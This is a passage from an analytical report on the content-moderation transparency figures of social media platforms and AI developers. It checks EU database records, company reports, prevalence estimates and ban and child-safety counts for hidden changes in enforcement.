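The same 1,000 actions would nearly double LinkedIn's daily total but barely change TikTok's. If all 1,000 were on comments 45 days old and everything else was new, LinkedIn's average delay would rise from zero to about 20 days, while TikTok's would rise by 25 minutes.

A level count is therefore much better evidence about some platforms than about others. An extra 1,000 removals a day in the week before the vote would almost certainly have produced a visible peak in LinkedIn's count, whereas an extra 26,000 a day would have raised TikTok's volume by only 1%.

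The September peak was identifiable partly because of its size and partly because LinkedIn chose a specific category. The job offers of 8 May also produced a clear peak at LinkedIn, but nobody could connect it to anything. Daily records helped too, because 1,000 extra removals would have raised LinkedIn's half-yearly total for July to December by only about 0.5%, which no reader would have noticed.

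### Vague and implausible records

Platforms must choose a category for every decision, but some categories are very broad. The broadest in common use is "scope of platform service", which covers nudity, banned goods and services, and restrictions based on age, location or language. Shahi and colleagues found that its average share was 42.68% in the database's first 100 days, up to 2 January 2024, and 41.04% in the last 100 days of their study, up to 31 October.

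That average hides larger changes at individual platforms, as with the offsetting described earlier. Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X used the category more, YouTube and Snapchat used it considerably less, and only TikTok and Pinterest stayed about the same.

Platforms could add detail in the optional fields, but Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and TikTok never filled in any of them, and the other four used a few in a small share of their records. All eight met the database's formal requirements by completing the required fields, but they left out the context that might have explained most of the eight peaks.

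Some statements filed by TikTok, Facebook, Snapchat and LinkedIn are clearly wrong because they date the platform's action before the user published the content. These were a tiny share of the total, but small errors can matter once a researcher filters the data. TikTok's 12,000 faulty records from a single day equal about ten days of all LinkedIn's statements.

X's records are the hardest to believe. It reported zero delay, and in 99% of its recent records it said it had used no automation. Most of its actions concerned synthetic media such as deepfakes, which are difficult to recognise by eye. If these records were accurate, X's staff would have had to find and judge each item on the day a user posted it. On other platforms, short delays go together with heavy automation. X reported in much the same way in both periods, so its steady delay figures are not evidence that it responded at a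 steady speed.

Filing volumes can also change for reasons outsiders cannot see. Instagram filed 8.1 million statements in the database's first 100 days, or 81,000 a day. From March to October 2024 it averaged 1.2 million a day, about 15 times as many. Instagram may have restricted far more content, or may have started to record actions it had previously left out. The changes the researchers found around the elections were all far smaller.

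### Four explanations for the level counts

Tessa and colleagues discuss several reasons why the records might show so little but do not choose between them, and their data cannot show which is correct. The study does not prove that any platform concealed a change, and the researchers caution that the missing signal is not definitive evidence that platforms took no action.

The platforms may have changed nothing, perhaps because they thought their existing practices were good enough. Their risk assessments contradict this by describing measures specific to the elections, but these are the companies' own accounts, and the EU had not prescribed a method for writing them. The platforms may also have had little extra to remove, even if they assigned more people to monitoring. Brussels Signal's *No evidence of major disinformation incidents during EU elections, Commission admits* (2024) quotes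 an official report that the European Digital Media Observatory, a network of fact-checkers and researchers, detected no major disinformation incident. However, the same report mentioned some increase in misinformation before the vote, and other analyses cited by Tessa and colleagues documented false stories about electoral fraud and foreign manipulation.

Part of the gap certainly exists because some measures created no records. The companies' accounts include information panels, warning videos and reporting channels for authorities, which could not appear in the database. This explanation fits both the risk assessments and the counts that stayed level, and it doesn't require anyone to have reported falsely. But platforms also claimed to have removed content and closed accounts, and those actions should have produced statements of reasons.

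The faulty dates, empty optional fields and X's delays show that the records are unreliable, but not that platforms left out actions or details in election cases in particular. To test for that, an outsider would need to look for a known removal in the database. DRI (Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organisation that monitors elections) reported 116 suspicious political accounts to TikTok, which removed 53 of them. The records do not name accounts, so nobody outside TikTok can check whether the database includes those 53 removals.

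**The records are complete, but too broad or too numerous to show the change.** This would be aggregation masking, and it could easily happen given the companies' own numbers. TikTok's 43,000 misinformation removals and 2,600 election removals come to about 1,600 a day, or 0.06% of its average daily volume. Even if TikTok had normally removed none, its daily count would have looked level. Meta's 170,000 advertisements come to about 0.04% of what Facebook and Instagram together filed per day. YouTube's channels and videos in total amount to less than 1% of its volume on one average day.

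A level count was therefore likely for the largest platforms whether or not they became stricter. Independent evidence that they did is missing, so nobody can say that masking occurred.

The researchers combined all categories in their trend figures and examined individual categories only on and around the peaks. A daily count of the election category alone, from the same database, would remove most of the dilution and might narrow the possibilities. It would work only for platforms that used the category consistently, as LinkedIn did on 11 September, and not for one that filed the same cases under "scope of platform service".

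#### What the Commission's investigations add

Tessa and colleagues note that the Commission opened formal proceedings against Facebook, Instagram and X over risks to elections, and that the suspected failings were not visible in the database. This evidence supports their view that the database is a weak oversight tool, but it is less useful for choosing among the four explanations.

One problem is timing, because the European Commission opened its cases against X and Meta before the June vote, so they rested on suspicions about the companies' earlier conduct. The Commission's *List designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* (2026) dates the X case to December 2023 and the Meta case to 30 April 2024. A third case, against TikTok, began in December 2024 and arose from the Romanian presidential election of the previous month.

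Statements of reasons also miss some of the conduct under investigation. The Commission suspected Meta of failings over deceptive advertising and political content, and of not offering outsiders an effective tool for monitoring elections in real time, according to SCL's *Commission opens formal proceedings against Facebook and Instagram* (2024). The case against X includes the effectiveness of Community Notes, which users write to add context to posts, according to Quaritsch's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?*. Companies file statements of reasons when they restrict something, so even a perfect set of statements would not reveal that a monitoring tool was missing or that the notes did not work.

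The cases have also produced no ruling that could serve as a standard. When Quaritsch wrote, the Commission had fined X over other matters but had not yet published any decision on platforms and elections. She adds that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines define in practical terms what adequate election measures are. In October 2026, the Commission was still asking TikTok for evidence about Romania, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). Several of its more recent preliminary findings concern other subjects. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) covers findings on addictive design at Facebook and Instagram, and the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (December 2026) covers findings on scam advertisements on the same two platforms.

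## Platform figures checked against second records and known policy changes

Counts stayed level around the 2024 elections, but nobody had independent evidence of what the platforms did, so it remained unclear whether they had changed anything. Researchers can partly get around this problem in two ways. They can compare two official records of the same decisions, which ought to agree, or check whether a policy change with a publicly known date shows up in the company's figures.

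### One set of decisions, two official records

For data from July 2025 onwards, transparency reports and the Transparency Database use the same categories, so researchers can compare them automatically. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Amaury Trujillo, Benedetta Tessa and Stefano Cresci compared all 630 million statements of reasons from the eight largest social media platforms for July to December 2025 with the totals in the companies' own reports. This was the first half-year under the EU's common template.

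Platforms take most moderation actions on their own initiative, against content that breaks their terms. The two records of these actions should match. The table gives the numbers in millions.

| Platform | Database | Company's report | Report divided by database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | 0.93 |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 48.98 | 48.25 | 0.99 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | 1.05 |
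| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | 1.09 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | 1.5 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | 27 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | 29 |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.17 | 29.95 | about 180 |
| X | none | 20.87 | – |

YouTube filed roughly one statement for every 180 actions it reported taking against user content. TikTok's gap is smaller in proportion but the largest in absolute terms. Nearly 90 million actions in its report have no counterpart in the database, more than half the net difference across all eight platforms.

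Mislabelled statements explain little of this gap. Snapchat filed 1.76 million statements as responses to users' notices about illegal content, but its report lists only 2,961 such actions, so it probably mislabelled many of its own-initiative actions. Even so, it filed only 2.45 million statements of any kind, far short of the 19.79 million own-initiative actions in its report. LinkedIn filed a total of 0.18 million statements, against 4.01 million own-initiative actions in its report. YouTube filed at most 2.9 million statements about anything other than advertisements.

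Platforms may have lawfully omitted some of the missing rows. They need not issue a statement for spam or for users they cannot contact, but they might still include those removals in their totals. It is unknown how much of the gap this explains. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that platforms produce the two records through partly separate workflows, which apply different interpretations of the rules.

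Since the database opened, X has filed statements only about illegal content, nearly all of it synthetic media, and none about enforcing its own terms. The 628,000 X records in the 2024 election study therefore covered a narrow part of the company's moderation. X could have doubled or halved its own-initiative removals that June without changing the number of records, because those removals were missing from the database rather than masked by aggregation.

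Close agreement between two records is only partly reassuring, because a small percentage gap can still be a large number of actions. Facebook's two figures differ by 7%, which is 12 million actions, far more than the 43,000 misinformation removals that TikTok announced for its four election weeks.

The mismatches also appear in actions that began with an outside complaint. EU law gives priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations with recognised expertise in illegal content. YouTube reported 84 actions on their notices but filed only one statement, while X reported 922 and filed none.

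### Late and missing filings

LinkedIn and Snapchat generally filed their statements on the day of the decision, and YouTube filed about a day later. TikTok filed nothing on 36 days of the half-year, and its median wait between decision and filing was 17.6 days. X filed a few statements on four of the first 56 days and almost none on the others. It then worked through the backlog, and its median wait was 30.9 days.

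The election study measured the time between a user's post and the platform's action. The delay here runs from the platform's decision to the filing of its record, so a long delay means late paperwork rather than slow moderation. But counting X's rows by filing date would make it look as if the company almost stopped moderating illegal content in July and most of August 2025.

Counting by decision date avoids that mistake once the backlog has been filed, but it doesn't help someone following an election day by day. Filing a backlog also creates peaks in daily counts by filing date. Pinterest filed nothing for 16 days in early October and caught up the following week, which could look like a burst of enforcement. YouTube had a two-day spike in mid-November with no increase in delay, so a backlog probably didn't cause it.

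### What the common template did and did not fix

When the first reports on the new template appeared, the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) predicted that shared categories would allow consistency checks at scale and help identify mismatches. The prediction was right, and the template's most useful result so far is a precise measurement of how badly the two records disagree.

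The template also improved some reports considerably. Trujillo and colleagues graded each platform's reporting from 1 to 5. X scored 1.00 for its database records but 4.67 for its transparency report, tying with Facebook and Instagram for the highest report score.

Companies still use the same terms to mean different things, most clearly when they report automation. Before the template, *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) noted that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation but marked no actions as fully automated in the database. Papaevangelou and Votta cited work that had found the same contradiction at X. All three platforms were still doing this in late 2025. At YouTube, the two counts of advertising actions agree to within 2%, but the share that involved automation differs by about 46 percentage points.

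Under the template, platforms should report the accuracy of their automated systems in each official EU language. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported it by country instead, and Pinterest did not report it. YouTube also reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Readers need user numbers to calculate removal rates, and dividing Dutch removals by 47 million would make the rate look far too low.

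*Recall*, a new figure, is the share of violating items that a system catches, which is close to the "share detected" in the formula for a safety-action count. Facebook reported a recall of 52% for its automated moderation, and Instagram reported 73%. In principle, a fall in recall from one half-year to the next would show that detection had weakened, even if a rise in abuse kept the count steady.

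The reported values are not yet comparable enough for that. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for user content and 99.96% for advertisements, so it may have calculated the two differently. Its accuracy for user content was still 98.9%, which is possible because almost everything users post is harmless, so software that flagged nothing would be right about nearly every item.

### Which policy changes can be tested

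The second test starts from a known change in conduct, so it can only use changes that became public. A company announced one of the three below, another happened around a highly publicised sale, and researchers argued over the third. The test would miss a two-week relaxation of enforcement that was never disclosed.

Using known policy changes biases the test towards finding that published figures work. Announced changes tend to be large and lasting, so they are easy to see in a total, and readers who know the date look more closely at the figures around it. A company that is proud of a change also has a reason to point it out. Even if the figures had shown all three changes, quiet ones could still go unnoticed most of the time. A failure to show a well-known change is therefore strong evidence that published figures can hide changes.

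### Meta's looser rules of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta loosened both its rules and its enforcement. EFF, an American digital-rights group, noted that the revised policy on hateful conduct allowed users to argue for excluding people from teaching, police and military jobs because of their gender or sexual orientation. The policy also dropped a ban on comparing people to filth or objects because of such characteristics.

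Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes the changes to enforcement. For less severe violations, the company relied more on users to report posts before it acted. It turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes and raised the confidence the remaining systems needed to remove anything. It also required several layers of review for some removals.

In terms of the formula, fewer posts counted as violations, Meta detected a smaller share of those violations, and it acted on a smaller share of the ones it detected. Each change lowers the count, so they could not offset one another.

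#### The counts fell

Meta reported that it acted on less content across a range of policy areas and found a smaller share of that content before a user complained. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported the largest changes at Facebook. Facebook took 3.4 million actions against hateful content in the first quarter, the fewest since 2018. Spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million, and fake account removals from 1.4 billion to 1 billion.

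This result is evidence against masking. The seven-year low would have shown a reader unaware of the January announcement that something had changed in hateful conduct. Social Media Today also reported a steep drop in action on bullying and harassment in the next quarter's data. The breakdown by category and quarter and the long run of earlier figures helped make these changes visible.

The same reader could not have told why the counts fell. A narrower rule, weaker detection and a higher enforcement threshold would each have lowered the hateful-conduct figure, and Meta introduced all three together. Other figures in the report changed for reasons unrelated to leniency. Facebook's actions against organised hate fell because of a software bug, and Instagram's spam actions rose because Meta had adjusted its detection technology. Readers know this only because Meta explained it. The fall in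 fake accounts is the weakest evidence of the set, since that number has always varied with attackers' behaviour.

#### What prevalence showed

Prevalence estimates how much violating content is left after enforcement, so it should be a better measure than a count. For posts, it is the estimated share of content views in which a user sees something that breaks the rules. Meta samples content, has it labelled for violations and calculates the share, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024).

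Meta stressed that prevalence stayed largely the same in most areas after January 2025. There were two exceptions, both on Facebook. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in such posts in March. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, an increase of roughly 40%, and Meta named its own effort to make fewer mistakes as one of the causes.

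Later reports followed the violent content further:

| Quarter | Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| January–March 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| April–June 2025 | A further increase | Changes to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which affect how samples are labelled |
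| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The estimate roughly tripled in eighteen months. In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta attributed a rise directly to its own relaxed enforcement and said it had since taken steps to limit the effect. This is the best evidence among these cases that prevalence figures can reveal a change in a company's conduct, because the published figure showed the change and the company publicly confirmed the cause.

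The next jump is much harder to interpret. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed most of it to better-trained reviewers, and Meta had given a similar explanation for a rise in mid-2024. The explanation for the later jump is plausible, because small labelling errors matter at such low rates. If reviewers wrongly mark two harmless items in every 10,000 as violations, a true prevalence of 0.07% becomes 0.09%, as large a shift as the one after January 2025. But a real increase in the same quarter would look the same, and outsiders cannot separate the two unless Meta has its old samples labelled again under the new training.

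The method then changed again. Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence. In the following report, which covers the first half of 2026, Meta attributed the rise in violent content to real-world events. A reader comparing that report's figure with the previous one also has to allow for the new way of measuring.

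Prevalence counts only what the current rules forbid, so loosening the rules can hide changes in what users see. Suppose that ten of every 10,000 views are of hateful posts, and a new policy permits four of the ten. Prevalence drops from 0.10% to 0.06%, although users see the same posts. If weaker enforcement then lets views of forbidden posts grow from six to ten, prevalence returns to 0.10%, but fourteen of every 10,000 views are now of posts that the old rules would have banned. Meta did not list hateful conduct among the areas where prevalence rose in early 2025. It had narrowed that policy, however, so steady prevalence there would be weak evidence about what users saw.

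Measuring prevalence over short periods also requires a lot of labelling. With simple random sampling, a company would need to label about a million views to estimate a prevalence of 0.07% to within 0.005 percentage points. A separate estimate for one country in the two weeks before a vote would need another million. More efficient sampling reduces this number, but quarterly, worldwide estimates are still much easier to produce, and they average out brief changes, as counts do.

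#### Fewer mistakes, or fewer removals?

Meta's preferred measure of success was the number of posts it removed wrongly. It reported halving these mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025 and later put the reduction at more than 75%. Social Media Today objected that a company that enforces less will inevitably make fewer mistakes. If a company removes 100 posts, 15 of them wrongly, and then halves its removals at random, it will make about half as many mistakes without judging any post more carefully.

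*Precision*, the share of removals that are correct, avoids that problem. Meta first published worldwide precision figures for July to September 2025, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. It had earlier estimated that one or two in ten of its removals in December 2024 might have been wrong, which implies a precision of 80–90%. The two estimates may not cover exactly the same actions, but they suggest that precision improved much less than the number of mistakes fell. Much of the fall in mistakes could reflect fewer removals.

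### Twitter's figures before and after its sale

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. The last worldwide figures from before the sale cover January to June 2022, and X's *Global Transparency Report H1 2024* covers the same months two years later. No comparable figures exist for the eighteen months in between, which include the sale. The figures can show that something changed over the two years, but not when it changed or how much of the change came from the new owner's decisions.

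Twitter had suspended 1.6 million accounts in its half-year, and X suspended 5.3 million. Both totals leave out spam, for which X suspended another 464 million accounts. Two news outlets interpreted the new report in opposite ways, and the higher count is consistent with both. SiliconANGLE (2024) wrote that the figures seemed to contradict the idea that X moderated lightly, while Fortune (2024) took them as support for advertisers' worries about increasing hateful and abusive content.

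The categories tell a more complicated story:

| | Twitter, January–June 2022 | X, January–June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspensions for hateful conduct | 111,056 | 2,361 |
| Suspensions for abuse and harassment | 96,284 | 1,102,778 |
| Suspensions for child sexual exploitation or child safety | 691,704 | 2,781,634 |
| All suspensions, without spam | 1,618,855 | 5,296,870 |
| Posts removed | 6,586,109 | 4,885,953 |
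| Posts labelled | not given | 5,790,027 |

X's suspensions for hateful conduct fell by 98% while its total suspensions tripled. X may have almost stopped suspending people for hateful conduct, or it may have relabelled such cases as abuse and harassment, a category in which suspensions rose more than elevenfold. Adding the two categories together gives a fivefold rise that doesn't depend on which of the two labels X used, but the combined figure can't show whether X began to treat hatred more leniently than other abuse.

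Child safety accounts for more than half of the rise in the total. According to X's report, the company also suspends people who merely engage with abuse material, for example by liking or bookmarking it. Twitter's figures do not show whether it did the same, so the category may cover more kinds of behaviour than it used to.

X removed about a quarter fewer posts than the 6.6 million Twitter had removed. X's headline figure of 10.7 million is higher because it counts posts "removed or labeled", while Twitter's counts only removals. The drop in removals fits the company's stated approach of making some posts harder to find instead of removing them.

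#### Removals and labels at X in 2024

The clearest case of offsetting in any of these records is between X's two reports for 2024. The table combines the first report's figures for abuse, harassment and hateful conduct with those in X's *Global Transparency Report H2 2024*.

| Abuse, harassment and hateful conduct | January–June 2024 | July–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 2,247,107 | 1,114,206 | −50% |
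| Posts labelled | 5,351,689 | 6,443,330 | +20% |
| Posts removed or labelled | 7,598,796 | 7,557,536 | −0.5% |

X removed about half as many posts for abuse, harassment and hateful conduct as in the previous half-year, but the combined total of posts removed or labelled barely changed. Human reviewers removed about 1.13 million fewer posts, while software applied about 1.12 million more labels. X's summary tables do not give this combined total. They list the categories separately, with posts "removed or labeled" falling by 44% for abuse and harassment and rising by 23% for hateful conduct. Readers could see both changes but could not tell that X was removing fewer posts and labelling more. Across all categories, the total fell by only 5%, although removals fell by about a third.

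Whether this is masking in the strict sense depends on why removals fell. Users' reports about these categories fell by 15%, so a decline in complaints could explain part of the drop but hardly half. Posts may also have become milder and so received more labels. A change in X's conduct is more likely, though the published figures do not prove it. X published the two components separately a few pages later, so a careful reader could find the shift.

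Other differences between the two reports come from changes in definitions. The number of posts X removed under its child-safety heading fell from 14,571 to 2,781. According to a footnote, the second figure excludes other violations of the child-safety policy, such as images of physical abuse. Without the footnote, a reader might think that X had largely stopped removing this material.

X also publishes a "post violation rate", which is the share of all posts that the company acted on. Despite its name, the rate doesn't measure prevalence, because it leaves out violations that X missed, as the company acknowledges. It would therefore fall if X stopped looking. Two of the rates in the second report also cannot both be shares of the same total, because X lists 2,781 posts for child sexual exploitation with a rate of 0.0004%, and 143,813 posts for non-consensual nudity with a rate of only 0.0002%.

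### Facebook's emergency measures in 2020

After the November 2020 US presidential election, Facebook temporarily changed how its news feed ranked posts to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The company's main enforcement count could not reflect this change, because it covers posts Facebook removed or put behind a warning, not posts it showed to fewer people. Facebook published no prevalence figure for misinformation either.

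Facebook did report a fall in the prevalence of hate speech, a neighbouring category, from 0.10–0.11% of views in the third quarter of 2020 to 0.07–0.08% in the fourth. It attributed much of the fall to changes in the news feed. Readers could learn from these figures that people were seeing less hate speech, but not that some of the changes began around the election and were meant to be temporary, because a single figure covered October to December.

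The omission later affected research. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023, *Science*) described an experiment that ran around the election. Some users saw posts in chronological order, while the control group kept Facebook's usual ranking. The first group saw more content from untrustworthy sources, which suggested that Facebook's algorithm normally reduces the amount of such content users see.

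Bagchi and colleagues (2024) disputed that reading in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter to the same journal. They showed that the emergency measures had reduced misinformation in the control group's feeds during the experiment. The comparison was still valid for those months, but the algorithm it tested included temporary changes, and readers could easily mistake the result for a description of Facebook in ordinary times. The original team worked with Meta and had data on what individual users saw, far more than any transparency report contains, but its paper still did not account for the change.

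## Account bans and child-safety reports at AI developers

AI developers publish much less about their enforcement than the large platforms do, and outsiders have no database of individual bans to compare with the totals. The main figure is Anthropic's half-yearly count of banned accounts, which rose almost eightfold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The published figures do not show whether Anthropic became stricter, gained more users or faced more abuse.

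### Anthropic's ban totals

Anthropic (2025) published its figures for the second half of 2024 in February 2025 and has since added figures for three more half-year periods. The percentages below are calculated from its rounded numbers.

| Half-year | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
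| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Control limits based on the first three totals would run from zero to about 2.6 million. Three figures are far too few for reliable limits, but 11.4 million is so far above the upper limit that ordinary variation can't plausibly explain it.

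The jump also makes the next total harder to interpret. With all four half-years included, the limits run from zero to about 13.5 million bans. If Anthropic then reported one million, readers would notice the fall but could not tell whether enforcement had collapsed or the count had returned to normal.

Anthropic also changed how it describes its enforcement, but the change came too early to explain the jump by itself. In August 2025, it still wrote that it might act against users who violated its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may not do with its products (Anthropic, 2025). In January 2026, it added its consumer and commercial terms of service and its supported-region policy to its listed grounds for action (Anthropic, 2026). The new wording first accompanied the total for July to December 2025, which was about twice the previous one. The wording was the same six months later,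 when the total was eight times as high.

Anthropic may have begun to count more kinds of ban, or the longer list may only describe more fully what it had always counted. Anthropic gives no definition of "banned accounts" that would settle this. Readers don't know whether the count includes temporary suspensions or accounts that Anthropic blocks at sign-up, or whether it excludes bans that Anthropic later overturns.

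### Possible causes of the eightfold rise

Each factor in the formula for a safety-action count could have contributed:

- **More users.** If nothing else changed, Anthropic would have needed almost eight times as many accounts as in the previous half-year. It publishes no number of accounts beside the ban total.
- **More abuse per user.** One person can open thousands of accounts, so a few groups with automated sign-up tools could add millions of bans.
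- **Better detection.** Anthropic uses specially adapted versions of Claude, called classifiers, to look for particular kinds of violation. New or improved classifiers would find more of them.
- **A lower enforcement threshold.** Anthropic may have begun to ban users whom it used to warn, or enforced its regional limits more strictly.
- **Different counting.** It may have started to include accounts that it previously left out.

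These causes can also push the number of bans in opposite directions. If fake sign-ups made violations sixteen times as common while Anthropic detected half as large a share of them, bans would still rise eightfold, so even an increase this large is compatible with weaker enforcement.

Public information about individual cases helps little. *Anthropic Exposes 16M Query Theft Campaign by Chinese AI Labs* (Kim, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fake accounts to evade its regional restrictions and copy Claude's capabilities. If Anthropic banned all of those accounts in the first half of 2026, they made up 0.2% of the total. Most readers would consider this a major case, but including or excluding it would not change the rounded total of 11.4 million.

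In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5–7% of its revenue from January to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). At least some violators were therefore paying customers. But a share of revenue cannot be converted into a number of accounts, and the estimate covers three more months than the ban total.

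### What the appeals show

Appeals rose almost as fast as bans, staying at about 3.5 per 100 bans. That rate would have dropped sharply if the extra bans had fallen only on automated accounts that nobody wanted back. This suggests that many of the newly banned accounts had owners who cared about them, but the evidence is weak because fraudsters can also appeal and can automate their appeals.

The number of overturned bans rose much faster, from 1,700 to 42,000. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse a decision. Users with good cases may also have become more likely to appeal.

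Dividing overturned bans by appeals gives only an approximate success rate, because appeals may concern earlier bans, and Anthropic may receive an appeal in one half-year and decide it in a later one. If most of the 11.4 million bans came in June, many of the resulting appeals would appear in the next report.

The rate also doesn't measure how often Anthropic bans people wrongly. If the overturned bans were the only mistakes, the error rate was about 0.4%. If users who did not appeal had cases as good as those who did, Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. Users with good cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the number lower, but the published figures do not narrow it further.

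In October 2026, when developers were complaining about a new wave of bans, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 published *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案*. The article described appeals as almost useless because about nine in ten failed, but did not mention that a larger share had failed in every earlier half-year. It also used the January–June ban total as evidence of how severe Anthropic had become. The October bans will be counted with those from five other months in the July–December total, which Anthropic will probably publish in early 2027 if it keeps to its past schedule.

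### EU reports from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's report under the Digital Services Act covers all six months of the ban total for July to December 2025, but it is much narrower in scope and counts different actions. It includes Anthropic's own measures against accounts and also web links that its outside search provider blocked at its direction. Neither the report's count nor the ban total changes when Claude simply refuses a harmful request.

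Readers can roughly check the number of account terminations in the EU report against Anthropic's total of about 2.14 million banned accounts in all of 2025. A number above that total would mean there was an error or a different definition, but a lower one would not confirm either record, because nobody outside Anthropic knows what share of its bans concerned Claude.ai users in the EU.

OpenAI's EU transparency report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, its search function, customised versions called GPTs, the developer forum and the first version of the Sora video tool. Its cover letter, *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, describes several counting rules that could hide a change in conduct. The company counts actions rather than items, so removing one item and closing the account behind it counts as two actions. It also records warnings to users under "suspension".

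Suppose OpenAI suspended 1,000 users one year, then suspended 200 and warned 800 the next. It would report 1,000 actions under "suspension" both years, although it had become much more lenient. This would be aggregation masking in the strict sense. OpenAI discloses that it counts warnings under "suspension", so readers know about the risk, but they would need separate figures for warnings to see whether it had happened.

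The response times have a similar weakness. For a broad category such as the protection of minors, OpenAI takes the median time for each subcategory and then reports the median of those medians, without weighting them by the number of reports. If three subcategories have medians of one, two and three hours, the category's figure is two hours. If the slowest subcategory's median then rises to 100 hours, the figure is still two hours, even if that subcategory contains nearly all the reports.

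### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has published more detail about a small group of bans. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each user had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. They also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, which combined the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact.

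The share of users with at least a medium score rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. If the accounts were split fairly evenly between the two periods, a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be due to how Anthropic selected the accounts.

The researchers chose accounts they had enough detail about to identify techniques. Investigators probably learn more about serious cases because they spend more time on them. Suppose serious and minor cases were equally likely to enter the sample in the first period, but serious cases were two and a half times as likely as minor ones to enter it in the second. The share of serious cases in the sample would then rise from 33% to about 56% even if attackers behaved as before.

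Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. They also point to an 8.9% rise in requests for help with finding valid accounts inside a network and an 8.6% fall in requests for help with phishing. These changes fit their view that attackers increasingly use AI after breaking in, but the figures come from the same selected accounts. The risk scores also draw partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so a change in the classifiers could affect the scores.

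The sample is good evidence that particular kinds of misuse occurred. For example, 560 of the 832 users developed malware with Claude's help, and 54 used it to move through a network they had already broken into. The sample is poor evidence for the researchers' broader claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing, because the share of serious cases in a selected group can rise while the total number of attackers falls.

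The sample also cannot explain Anthropic's ban total, since its 832 accounts equal fewer than six in every 10,000 bans that the company reported for July to December 2025 alone. Anthropic's later threat report, which covers selected cases from December 2025 to August 2026, is broader but has the same limitation. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), the report sorts cases into seven areas, including cyber operations, surveillance and fraud. Anthropic does not classify the 11.4 million bans by type of harm.

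### Anthropic's child-safety figures

Anthropic's reports of suspected child sexual abuse to NCMEC also rose steeply, but over the same period the company changed its detection methods and the unit it counted.

| Half-year | Published figure | Unit | Detection methods Anthropic named |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 421 | Pieces of content | Hash matching |
| January–June 2025 | 613 | Pieces of content | Hash matching |
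| July–December 2025 | 5,005 | Pieces of content | Hash matching and classifiers |
| January–June 2026 | 15,079 | Reports | Hash matching and classifiers |

*Hash matching* compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with fingerprints of known abuse material. It misses new images, which classifiers can recognise. Anthropic first mentioned classifiers alongside its figure for late 2025, which was eight times the previous one, so readers might attribute the rise to them.

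The breakdown for 2026 suggests otherwise. Anthropic (2026) attributed 12,614 reports to hash matching and 2,018 to the classifier for new material. The hash-matching reports alone were about twenty times the number of pieces of content Anthropic reported in the first half of 2025. More users, more image uploads, a longer list of fingerprints or wider scanning could each have caused that growth. Anthropic published no breakdown for late 2025, so the classifier's share may have been different then.

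Another 193 reports concerned other offences, such as grooming and trafficking. The three categories add up to 14,825, 254 fewer than the published total. Anthropic may have left some reports uncategorised or made an error. Double counting cannot explain the gap, because it would make the sum higher than the total.

The increase in reported content can't be calculated exactly because the earlier figure, 5,005, counts pieces of content, while the later one, 15,079, counts reports, which can each contain several pieces. If each report contained one piece, the amount of content tripled. If reports averaged 3.4 pieces, as OpenAI's did in early 2024, it grew about tenfold.

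### OpenAI's child-safety figures

OpenAI's figures include both units:

| Period | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
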